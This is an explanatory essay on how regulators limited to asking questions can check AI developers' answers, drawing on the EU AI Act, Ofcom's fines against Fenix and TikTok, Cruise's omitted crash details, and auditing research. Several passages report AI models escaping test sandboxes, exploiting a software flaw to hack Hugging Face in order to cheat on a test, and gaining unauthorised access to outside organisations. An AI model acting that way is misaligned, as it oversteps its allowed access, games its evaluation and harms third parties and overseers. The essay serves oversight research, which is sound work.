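# Verifying answers from AI developers when regulators can only pose questions

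## Oversight by question: what regulators ask and why they do not get the data

Companies that build large AI models hold nearly all the evidence about what those models do. They keep the logs of users' conversations, the training data, the results of internal tests and the weights, which are the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. The most limited way for a regulator to seek this evidence is query-only oversight, in which the regulator sends questions and receives answers but may not take the underlying data. The developer works out each answer on its own machines, with its own staff, and usually has a stake in the result.

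Other arrangements give a regulator more than written answers. A tax authority that copies a firm's books can redo any calculation and analyze the same data in new ways years later. On-site inspectors read the original records but do not take copies, so they see only what they think to open during the visit. Anyone with an account can test a model through its public interface without permission, but the test shows only how the model responds to that account today and cannot reveal the responses other people received last quarter. Most supervision combines these methods. Verification is hard when the regulator has only a number in a letter and no access to the records behind it.

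### Why developers refuse, and how far the reasons go

Developers cite trade secrets, users' privacy and the security of the weights as reasons for refusing. When the EU published a template for summaries of training data in July 2025, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons warned that confidential business information was at stake and that the template "may not be misused to ask for overly detailed information". A rival that learned exactly which data went into a model, and in what proportions, would avoid much expensive trial and error.

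Privacy matters most for conversation logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and paste in their employers' unreleased code. A regulator that took millions of logs to look for a few hundred bad ones would be storing private information about many people who had done nothing wrong. Removing names only partly protects them, because people identify themselves in what they write.

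The weights raise a different worry, because each extra copy is one more that someone could steal. Whoever has a copy can run the model without the developer's filters, and nobody can recall a stolen one. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, explained in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the European Commission wants to know how developers keep humans, or AI, from stealing a model. A regulator worried about theft has some reason not to want its own copy.

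A company hiding misconduct would give the same reasons in the same words, so an outsider cannot tell an honest refusal from a dishonest one. Each reason also justifies withholding only some of the data. Privacy is a reason to withhold logs but hardly a reason to withhold a configuration file, and the risk of theft is a reason to guard weights but has little to do with a table of test results. The trade-secret argument is about leaks, which confidentiality rules partly address. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) restricts the disclosure of business secrets that the Commission obtains in its proceedings and requires outside experts to follow security protocols.

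There is some evidence that developers are reluctant to share even general descriptions of their data. The EU's AI Act requires them to publish only a summary of what they trained on, but Euractiv reported that many had given sketchy information or none. Trade secrecy might explain a thin summary, but it seems less likely to explain why some developers published nothing.

### What the AI Act allows

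The EU is the most useful real case because its law allows formal questions backed by penalties, and the Commission, the EU's executive, began asking such questions in 2026. The AI Act covers, among other things, "general-purpose" models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that provide these models and has been able to enforce the rules for them since 2 August 2026.

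The European Commission's first power is to ask for information. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it may request the documents that the law already obliges a developer to draw up, plus "any additional information that is necessary" to judge whether the developer complies. An information request is a formal question that the law obliges a company to answer correctly. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a bad answer. The developer's lawyers may write the reply, but the developer remains fully responsible if it is wrong.

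Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" or for not complying with a request for information. How well this deters developers depends on their odds of getting caught. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% for failed information requests, but the text in force has one ceiling for every breach it lists. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. If a misreport is any answer that is false, incomplete or misleading, whether by intent or by mistake, then a developer that took proper care and still got a number wrong has misreported without breaking this rule.

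A false answer can also go unpunished because nobody discovers it in time. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step it takes, including a new information request, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission may reopen a case that it closed based on incorrect information.

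The second power, set out in the European Commission's *Article 92*, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, either because the answers it received were insufficient or to investigate what the Act calls systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Commission may demand access through an API (the interface by which other software sends prompts to a model) or by further technical means, including source code. Under the implementing regulation, this access can extend to the weights, the machines that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also order the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. It can go further and order the developer to change or remove a product. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman Thomas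 Regnier reminded journalists in September that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

The EU starts with questions but can go further. It starts there partly because the law permits an evaluation to check compliance only where the information already gathered is insufficient, although an inquiry into systemic risk does not have to meet that condition. The AI Office also prefers to begin informally. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an official question-and-answer page, it describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Questions also take little staff time, and the unit that wields the powers had 36 people when they took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with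 a 36-person team*. The Commission has nonetheless sought advice on "embedded" evaluations, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

Article 92 is also about access to a *model*, and the implementing regulation does not list conversation logs among the kinds of access. The list is open-ended, and Article 91 is broad enough that the Commission might try to demand logs under it. But even in the EU, a regulator that asks "how often did this happen last quarter?" will most likely get a figure that the developer computed.

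### The requests of 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 companies, though not all received the same questions. Euractiv reported that the Commission asked the 30-odd companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal enquiries about copyright.

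The Commission sent the security questions to a smaller group of developers with the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models and the buildings and machines that house them, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Some leading developers received no such questions, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. In October, Virkkunen said the security questions included whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Commission wanted developers to describe what they do, and none of these accounts mentions a demand for logs or weights.

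The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered without a fine, though it may not answer falsely, and the Commission must adopt a formal decision to compel a reply. The AI Office seems to have borrowed the label, and Euractiv described a similar two-step procedure, in which a company risks a fine for silence only after a second request. The AI Act contains no such distinction. Article 91 does not use the word "simple" and obliges the developer to supply the information, while Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with "a request". Before the powers began, Agence Europe reported Virkkunen as saying that requests for information "will become mandatory". The Commission may choose to give a silent company more time, but the Act does not require it to. A false reply is punishable under either reading.

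A second round followed two incidents from the summer. During a test, two OpenAI models broke out of their closed environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Stan writes that the aim was to cheat on the test. An Anthropic model, also under test, gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin summarises. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

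A Commission spokesperson confirmed that it was still assessing the replies as of 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings might open that month or in January. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both escapes happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The dispute matters for the quality of the answers as well as for the fines, because a developer that believes the law does not cover its tests has an argument for interpreting questions about them as narrowly as possible.

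### Four kinds of question

These requests mix questions of quite different sorts, and the sort determines what evidence could ever bear on the answer.

Some questions are about a setting or a fact, such as whether the test environment has a route to the internet. The answer is in one place, perhaps a configuration file, and anyone who could see that file at the right time would know it. The timing matters because an engineer can change the setting an hour after the company replies.

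Other questions require a count from records, such as how many EU organisations an escaped agent reached. Answering that means going through the logs and applying a rule for what counts as "reached". The developer holds the logs and, unless the question is very carefully worded, also chooses the rule.

A question about a model's behaviour requires a test, because no file contains the answer. If a regulator asks how often a model helps people write malicious code, the developer has to run the model on a set of prompts and grade the responses. The result may not hold for other prompts or for the version that the public uses, and the regulator may have no way of knowing which version the developer tested.

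Finally, regulators ask about plans, such as what the company will do if somebody steals the weights. Nothing has happened yet that could make the answer true or false. A regulator can find out whether a written plan exists and who approved it, and, much later, whether the company followed it.

A single question from a regulator, such as "How do you monitor use after release?", can cover whether a filter is switched on, how many conversations it flagged, how well it recognises misuse, and what staff intend to do about the next serious case.

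### An answer of 40

A regulator depends most heavily on the developer's arithmetic when it asks for counts. Suppose a developer holds 10 million conversation logs for one quarter. Its filter, a program that scans conversations for signs of misuse, flagged 20,000 of them. In 400 of those, the model gave help that the developer's policy forbids. The regulator, which is not allowed to see the logs, asks how many flagged conversations contained such help, and the developer answers 40.

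The true count, 400, is 2% of the flagged conversations, or one in every 25,000 conversations overall. The reported count, 40, implies 0.2%, or one in 250,000. A careful company might well report 40, and a regulator with no other figure to compare it with has no more reason to suspect that the true count is 400 than that it is 4. An executive may have lied, or an analyst may have dropped a zero or counted only the cases a reviewer had already confirmed. The law treats these explanations very differently, but the regulator sees the same answer in each case.

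Many of the ways to check such an answer rest on two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A standard formula such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but if someone alters a comma in one of the 10 million logs, the string for the whole archive changes completely. The formula is easy to run, but its designers built it so that no feasible amount of computing will find a second file with the same hash, or recover a long unknown file from its hash. A very short file can be guessed. If it contains only a number below a million, a million tries are enough. The developer could therefore send the regulator 64 characters and keep the logs. If the regulator later got access to the logs, it could tell whether they were the same ones, but not whether they were complete to begin with. If an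 employee had deleted 360 of the bad conversations before computing the hash, the hash would still match the remaining logs.

The other tool is the digital signature. The signer has a pair of linked numbers, a secret key and a public one. Software computes the hash of a document and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the document, the signature and the public key can then check that the signature was made with that secret key and that nobody has changed the document since. The Commission already relies on such signatures. The implementing regulation requires companies to put a "qualified electronic signature" on documents they send digitally. This is the strictest grade in EU law, for which a supervised provider first verifies the signer's identity. If the Commission cannot verify the signature, it treats the document as never received. In the invented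 case, then, the regulator would know who signed the letter and that no one had tampered with it on the way, and the developer could not easily disown it. But the signature would be valid whether the letter gave the number as 40 or as 400, so it would not show that the number was true.

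## What makes an answer true, complete and relevant

A regulator that receives the figure 40 needs more than a valid signature to rely on it. The figure must be true, meaning it matches the developer's records. The answer must also be complete, so the developer must not leave out anything the regulator asked for or anything that would change how the regulator reads the rest. The developer must use the words of the question as the regulator meant them. The answer must also concern the system and period the regulator asked about, not a similar product or a neighbouring month.

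An answer can meet any three of these requirements and fail the fourth. In the invented case, the true count is 400 out of 20,000 flagged conversations, but the developer could arrive at 40 in at least four ways.

An analyst might find all 400 conversations and type 40, which is false. Or staff might read a random tenth of the flagged conversations, 2,000 in all, and find forbidden help in 40. "Our reviewers found 40 such conversations" would then be true but incomplete, because it omits that nobody read the other 18,000. With that fact, the regulator could multiply by ten and get close to the real total. The developer might also take "help" to mean complete, working instructions, which only 40 of the conversations contain. Finally, the logs might move to a slower archive after nine days, so that the analyst's search covered only the last nine days of the quarter. If the 400 conversations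 were spread evenly over the quarter's 91 days, those nine days would contain about 40.

These failures overlap in practice. A letter that presents the reviewers' 40 as the total for the quarter is both false and incomplete. Keeping the failures separate is still useful because each takes different evidence to expose. A recount of the same records would catch the typing error, but catching the narrow definition requires reading the developer's counting rule, and catching the nine-day search requires checking the dates.

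Completeness is usually the hardest to check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why for training data, using the statistical terms precision and recall. Precision concerns whether the data a developer disclosed were really in the training set, and recall concerns whether the developer disclosed all the training data. A tester can check precision by, for example, comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the disclosed text and to text from elsewhere. Recall is very difficult to test unless the tester already knows which missing items to look for. The same problem applies to the 40 conversations. Even if a regulator could read them and confirm that each contained forbidden help, it would learn nothing about the other 360.

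### How to defend 40

A narrow definition is especially awkward for a regulator because the developer can give a reason for it. Suppose the 360 conversations left out of the count contain partial help, such as buggy code, a list of ingredients without quantities, or advice the user could have found in a library. The developer's lawyers could argue that such replies do little harm and that counting them would make a safe product look dangerous. They might add that the company's safety team has always tracked only complete instructions, and point out that the regulator never defined "help".

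Some of this is reasonable, and a regulator interested in serious harm might even prefer the narrower count. But in the invented case the regulator asked about help *that the policy forbids*, so if the policy's text also forbids partial help, the developer should have counted it. The regulator would find this much harder to argue if it had asked only about "harmful" help.

The narrow definition looks like habit if the developer's internal reports had used it for a year before the question arrived, but like an attempt to lower the number if it first appeared in the draft reply. The simplest test is whether the developer disclosed the definition in its letter. A developer that writes "We found 40 conversations with complete instructions and did not count partial help" has honestly answered a slightly different question, and the regulator can ask for the rest.

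Legislators can cause the same problem by writing a narrow definition into the law. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's reporting law did not require OpenAI to file a report, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. The law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from what a model does outside an evaluation. A regulator's count of reports under that law would have missed this incident, even though no one had misreported anything.

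### Lies and honest mistakes

A liar states what they believe to be false so that others will believe it, while someone who makes an honest mistake believes what they state. People who did not bother to check fall between the two, as do people who suspected that a figure was wrong and chose not to find out.

A company's answer can be wrong although nobody lied, because the person who knows the fact is rarely the one who writes the reply to the regulator. An engineer may know that a search covered nine days, while a lawyer who has never seen the search writes that it covered "last quarter". A manager who wanted a low number could also deliberately cause such an error by asking the engineer for a quick count and not passing on the caveats.

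A regulator that has only the figure can learn a little about intent from the direction of the error. A company has little reason to lie in a way that makes it look worse, so an unflattering mistake is probably honest. A flattering mistake is weaker evidence of dishonesty. People tend to recheck a number that embarrasses them and accept one that looks fine, so even the honest mistakes that reach a regulator will tend to favour the company. Drafts, emails and witnesses are better evidence of intent, but they are all inside the company.

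### OnlyFans and the wrong age

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, received a plainly false answer when it asked about age checks on OnlyFans, a site that hosts pornography. The site's operator, Fenix International, uses another company's software to estimate a new user's age from a live selfie. The estimates can be wrong, so Fenix sets a "challenge age" above 18. People the software judges to be older than the challenge age can open an account, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. A higher challenge age makes it less likely that a teenager who looks like an adult will get through.

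Ofcom's *Final Decision CW/01283/04/24* (2025) records that Ofcom sent Fenix a formal request in June 2022, found the reply short on detail and asked again. On 5 September Fenix answered that the tool "is set for the age of 23", and Ofcom published that figure in October. When Ofcom sent another request in June 2023, Fenix repeated the figure and described its approach as "cautious". The challenge age had in fact been 20 since 1 November 2021, when a contract programmer entered the wrong number as the tool went live.

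The software supplier revealed the error by accident on 3 January 2024, when it presented slides to Fenix that gave the challenge age as 20. It confirmed the figure the next day. Fenix raised the setting to 23, lowered it to 21 a few days later, and told Ofcom on 22 January, 18 days after the supplier's confirmation. By then the false answer had gone uncorrected for more than 16 months, and the wrong setting had gone unnoticed for 26. Ofcom fined Fenix £1.05 million, reduced by 30% from £1.5 million because the company admitted liability and settled.

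Ofcom called Fenix's conduct careless and had no reason to believe it was deliberate or reckless. The executive responsible for the answers had relied on a team that apparently reported what the company had meant to do, and nobody compared that with the live system. When Ofcom asked a second time, it did not help because Fenix's staff still believed the same thing.

This was about the easiest question a regulator can ask, because the answer was a single number, stored in one place, which the company could have looked up in minutes. Ofcom fined the company only for its answer. It had also been investigating whether the age checks protected children properly, but it closed that part of the case without making findings (*Investigating OnlyFans' compliance with its duties to protect under-18s from restricted material*, 2024).

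### TikTok and the missing quarter

Ofcom asked TikTok about Family Pairing, the app's parental controls, for a report on how three video platforms protect children. TikTok later told Ofcom that the data it had supplied were wrong. A spokesperson quoted in The Independent's *TikTok fined £1.8m over failure to provide accurate information to Ofcom* said that the company had "inadvertently" sent figures that "significantly undercounted" use of the feature. The mistake seems to have gone against TikTok's interest, since a low figure makes parental controls look unpopular, and it is hard to see what the company would have gained by inventing one.

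Even so, TikTok was slow to admit the error and took even longer to correct the figures. Research Live's *Ofcom fines TikTok £1.875m over information sharing breach* reports that Ofcom had to remove details about the effectiveness of the parental controls from its report at a late stage. Ofcom published the rest on 14 December 2023 and opened an investigation the same day. TikTok promised to get accurate figures from a different data source, but these were also late. It supplied accurate but partial data on 28 March 2024, more than seven months after the original deadline. Ofcom fined it £1.875 million that July, reduced from £2.5 million, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Ofcom fines TikTok for failure to comply with information request* (2024).

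The corrected figure also covers the wrong period. Ofcom wanted data for April to June 2023. According to an update to *How are TikTok, Snap and Twitch protecting children from harmful videos?* (2023), TikTok reported that between 4% and 5% of its UK teenage users had Family Pairing switched on in February 2024. The new data came from a source with different retention policies, which presumably no longer held the records for spring 2023. The February figure doesn't show whether use had risen or fallen since spring 2023. Ofcom posted the update in March 2025, 15 months after the original report.

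### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, got into trouble over an omission. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull to the side of the road with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, requires companies to report such crashes within a day and to update the report on the tenth day. They must include "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise filed both reports without mentioning the dragging, and first described it to NHTSA in writing on 3 November. NHTSA's complaint was that Cruise knew about the dragging and left it out. The *Consent Order*, the settlement that the two sides signed in September 2024, does not identify any false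 sentence in the two reports.

Cruise did give NHTSA video evidence of the dragging. On a video call the morning after the crash, its employees tried to play the footage, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Later that day they sent a copy that showed it, so anyone at NHTSA who watched to the end could have seen what the written report lacked. NHTSA still imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million over the report. Cruise also reviewed its older reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

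Federal prosecutors went further than NHTSA on intent. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility, in a deferred prosecution agreement, for providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the agreement within three years. By then, Cruise had handed over the findings of an internal investigation and some legally privileged documents, and had made witnesses available. Both the prosecutors, who found intent at Cruise, and Ofcom, which found carelessness at Fenix, had to ask who inside the company had known what, and when.

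After the crash, California also revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver, and the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*. These consequences probably had more to do with safety than with paperwork.

NHTSA was better placed than an AI regulator that can only ask questions, because it had the footage and a crash on a city street has witnesses. If an AI developer leaves an event out of a description of its own logs, there may be no outsider who knows the event happened.

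### Six days at OpenAI

A developer can also limit what an answer will cover before work on it starts. This happened in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, even though the investigators saw far more than a regulator who can only ask questions would. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August 2026. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in a section on its process and limits.

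The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The investigators were also not to assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes would be effective.

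Within those limits they had a good deal of access. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI attested were unredacted. But they could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for datasets and work with what they received.

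The first set of roughly 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, was badly incomplete. The investigators checked it by drawing 100 messages at random from a separate record of what the AI agents had written to one another. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the senders of only three of those in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and could trace about a quarter. It then supplied a much broader set, which the investigators believe accounts for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Without the separate record, they might never have known how much was missing, and a regulator that receives only written answers has no such record.

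OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators therefore opened the report with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This was partly a safeguard, because if OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the investigators describe the cut, they could have said so there.

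Goyal and colleagues cite the same facts as an example of how little authority outside auditors have, even after a serious incident. They stress that this was the only external investigation, that three people did it in six days with seven agreed questions, and that OpenAI could redact the result. METR's account of a full investigation partly supports their view. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would take weeks or months, and the investigators would need to run every model involved.

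The critics and the investigators do not really contradict each other. The statement on redactions concerns what OpenAI removed from the investigators' text, while the critics are mostly worried about what the investigators never had the chance to examine. A reader could accept the whole statement and still not know whether, for example, OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate. The report is not misleading on this point, because it lists the exclusions. But a company could easily cite such a report later as proof that outsiders had "investigated the incident" without mentioning those exclusions.

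The date of publication could cause a similar confusion. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page account. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account before publication, and confirming its claims was out of scope, but someone who saw the two together might assume that they had checked it.

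### Writing a better question

Regulators cannot prevent lies by careful wording, but they can remove many of the excuses. In the invented case, the regulator might have written something like this:

> State how many of the conversations that began during the quarter (UTC) and that your misuse filter flagged contain at least one reply giving help forbidden by your usage policy as it stood on the first day of the quarter. Include partial help and conversations that no person has reviewed. Give a separate figure for each model version that served the public, and list any product, region or log store that you left out. Explain how you identified these conversations, and state how many of them a person read. Name the person who checked the figures against the logs, and give the date of the check. That person must certify the answer and correct it within five working days of learning that it is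 wrong.

A developer that still wanted to report 40 would now have to break an explicit instruction. It could not leave out partial help, and it would have to mention the archive it had not searched and the 18,000 conversations nobody had read. An analyst could still drop a zero, but a named colleague would be responsible for catching the error.

Definitions are the hardest part to get right. If the regulator uses the developer's own policy as the definition, the company cannot easily dispute it and may already use it. But a company with a lax policy will then report fewer violations than a company with a strict one. The regulator could write its own definition and apply it to everyone, but no company would have labelled its logs that way. Someone would have to go through the 20,000 flagged conversations again, which at a minute each would take more than 330 hours. Software could do it faster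 but would add errors. Applying a definition also takes some judgement. In 2024, Ofcom asked Fenix for its "applicable qualifying revenue" and supplied the legal provisions and guidance on what the term might mean, but Fenix's answer still relied on its own interpretation.

It helps to agree on the period and version a figure covers before counting begins. After the crash, NHTSA required Cruise to report every 90 days on its vehicles, the miles they had driven and whether a human safety operator was on board, broken down by postal code. Cruise also had to summarise each material update to its driving software. NHTSA and Cruise were to agree in advance on the safety measures and dates each report would cover. An AI regulator has a similar reason to ask for figures by version. If a developer replaces its model halfway through a quarter, a single total could hide that the new model gives forbidden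 help twice as often. However the question is worded, a developer could still count or test one model while serving the public another.

Regulators often forget to ask how an answer was produced until something has gone wrong. In July 2024, two years after its first request, Ofcom asked Fenix what steps it had taken to ensure that its answers were accurate. If Ofcom had asked in 2022, Fenix might have noticed that nobody had checked the live setting.

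A regulator can ask a precise question and still not learn what it needs to know. Shen and colleagues describe a "specification gap" in laws on AI training data, where the disclosures that legislators require often fall short of what their stated goals would need. California, for example, makes developers say whether their training data include personal information. A developer can truthfully answer "yes" without helping a person find out whether their own medical history is included. It would be safer for a regulator to start with the decision it has to make and work back to the figure it needs.

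Precision also has a drawback, because every exact definition excludes something. The breadth of NHTSA's request for "post-crash details" helped, because Cruise could hardly argue that dragging a pedestrian was not a post-crash detail. A regulator needs exact terms when it asks for a count, but probably does better with broad ones when it asks for an account of an incident. It can also end by asking whether the company knows of anything that would change how a reader understands the answer. A developer that knew about the unsearched archive and replied "no" would then have lied rather than merely left something out.

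The duty to correct an answer should have its own deadline. Ofcom expects companies to report an error "as soon as possible" and treated Fenix's 18-day delay as an aggravating factor, but Fenix had no fixed deadline. NHTSA, by contrast, requires a company that learns something materially new about a crash to file an updated report by the fifteenth of the following month.

The person who certifies an answer should state what they personally looked at, because a name alone adds little assurance. Fenix's executive could have honestly signed the figure of 23, since colleagues had confirmed it. The certificate should have stated the challenge age the executive saw on the live system and the date they saw it. Someone who had to write that would probably have opened the settings page first and found that the age was 20. If they had certified seeing 23 without looking, Ofcom would have had much stronger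 grounds for calling the answer a lie.

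## Checking answers against each other and against the public product

Even without logs or other special access, a regulator can compare a developer's answer with the developer's other answers, with what outsiders know, and with how the product behaves in public.

### Making the numbers add up

The easiest check is to ask for the same total broken down in several ways. In the invented case, the regulator could ask for the 40 conversations by week, by country and by product, and add up each table. If an analyst had typed 40 instead of 400, the weekly figures would probably still add up to 400, and the regulator would spot the missing zero. A weekly table would also expose the search that covered only the last nine days, because it would show no conversations in the first eleven weeks, about nine in the twelfth and about 31 in the thirteenth.

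Regulators can also compare answers about different quantities. If the developer had said in another letter that it closed 150 accounts that quarter because the model gave their owners forbidden help, 40 conversations would be too few, since each account must have had at least one. A developer that makes up figures as questions arrive will find it hard to stay consistent over several months.

A careful liar would copy the logs, delete 360 of the 400 bad conversations from the copy and compute every table from the rest, instead of inventing each figure. The counts by week, country and product would then each add up to 40, because the tables would describe real records. If the liar deleted conversations at random, even the proportions would look right. A country with 100 of the 400 would still have about 10 of the 40. The narrow definition of "help" would also pass, because the 40 conversations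 with complete instructions add up to 40 however the developer sorts them.

Arithmetic therefore catches mistakes and careless lies. It is still worth doing, because it costs almost nothing and many wrong answers are mistakes.

### Questions with known answers

The regulator can also ask about things it already knows. Its staff could open ordinary accounts and try to get forbidden help from the model. If three of the 400 bad conversations were theirs, they would know the date, country and product of each. The regulator could then ask for counts in narrow categories, such as conversations in Malta in the sixth week through the mobile app, where its own case was probably the only one. If the liar had deleted 360 conversations at random, each known case would have a one-in-ten chance of still being in the copy, and the chance that all three were still there would be about one in a thousand.

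The first difficulty is that the original question was about *flagged* conversations, and the regulator cannot see whether the filter flagged its own. The developer could honestly report a count of zero if the filter had missed them. The second is that the developer might recognise the regulator's accounts, perhaps from payment details or network addresses, and make sure to include those conversations.

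### Asking someone else

The wrong age setting at OnlyFans came to light because the software supplier had its own record of it. AI developers also depend on other companies. A contractor that reviews flagged conversations knows how many it marked as violations. A cloud company that rents machines to the developer may be unable to read the conversations, but its bills would help show whether the model had handled 10 million or 50 million. A business that builds its own product on the model may keep a copy of every exchange.

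Suppose one such business accounts for 20 of the 400 bad conversations. About two of these would remain in the liar's copy. If the regulator asked both companies about that customer's conversations, the customer would find 20 and the developer would report two. The liar could not fix this by editing the developer's records. They would have had to guess which customers the regulator would ask, or persuade the customer to lie as well. The developer could reply that its filter had missed the other 18, but that would mean admitting that the filter missed 90% of that customer's bad conversations, which would presumably also concern the regulator.

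This check does not always work. Some customers keep no logs, and some depend too heavily on the developer to want to embarrass it. The regulator may have no power to make customers answer. For the developer's own chat app, often only the users have another copy of the logs.

Outside records also rarely match the developer's exactly, so the regulator has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023, since revised) analyzed this problem for platforms that give auditors a dedicated interface. They proved that an auditor who sees only that interface cannot detect manipulation that meets the legal threshold, because the platform knows what the auditor will measure and can choose answers that pass. They cite a case from the 2024 European Parliament elections, when researchers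 compared data from TikTok's official interface with what its public one showed and found significant differences.

The second source can contain errors if the auditor knows how often it is wrong. In an experiment with census data on income, the auditor guessed people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. Among 127 cross-checked answers, an honest platform would produce about seven mismatches. It would produce more than 12 less than 5% of the time, so an auditor who raised the alarm only above 12 would seldom accuse an honest platform. Cross-checking 127 of 750 queries detected manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor must get the 94.2% figure from somewhere other than the platform, because a platform that could persuade the auditor to expect more mismatches could hide its manipulation among them. In the invented case, the regulator should likewise not simply take the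 developer's word that customers' counts are usually too high.

### What the answers still leave open

A regulator with a question about a model's behaviour can send test inputs and have the developer return the outputs. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied what a regulator can conclude if the company may replace the model after the test. They assumed that the new model must give the same outputs on the inputs already tested, since the regulator could send them again, but may behave differently on any other input.

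The regulator starts with the set of all models the company might be running. Each answer eliminates the models that would have answered differently, and those that remain are called the version space. For each remaining model, the regulator then calculates the property it cares about, such as how much more often a filter flags English conversations than Polish ones. The highest value minus the lowest is the most that any two remaining models can differ on that property. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof, to within a chosen error, if the regulator's estimate is within that error of the value for every remaining model.

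In a toy case, only eight conversations are possible, four in English and four in Polish. The filter either flags each one or does not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible filters. The regulator asks about two conversations in each language and learns that the filter flags one of the two in each language. The regulator's best estimate is that the filter treats the languages equally.

Sixteen filters fit those answers. One of them flags both of the remaining English conversations and neither of the remaining Polish ones, so in total it flags three quarters of the English conversations and one quarter of the Polish, a difference of 50 percentage points. Another does the reverse. The property can therefore be anywhere from −50 to +50, so the widest remaining gap is 100 points.

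Now suppose the regulator knows how the filter works. Each language has one conversation at each risk score from 1 to 4, and the filter flags everything at or above a cut-off, which may differ between languages. The regulator asks about the conversations with scores 2 and 3 in each language, and learns that the filter flags the 3 but not the 2 in both. The cut-off must therefore be 3 in both languages, so the filter also flags the 4 and doesn't flag the 1. Only one filter fits these answers, so the widest remaining gap is zero. Four questions were enough this time because the regulator knew what kind of rule the filter followed.

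Yan and Zhang give a method for choosing the questions. At each step, the regulator asks the question that would leave the fewest still to ask if it got the less helpful answer. No method without randomness needs fewer questions in the worst case, but finding the best question takes far too much computation for realistic models.

No such method can verify certain properties. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calls a property testable if any two models that answer every possible question identically must share it. Once the regulator has fixed which conversations count, it can test how often a filter flags Polish conversations, but it cannot test whether the developer trained on pirated books, because two models could behave identically even if only one was trained on them.

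### Why flexible models are harder to audit

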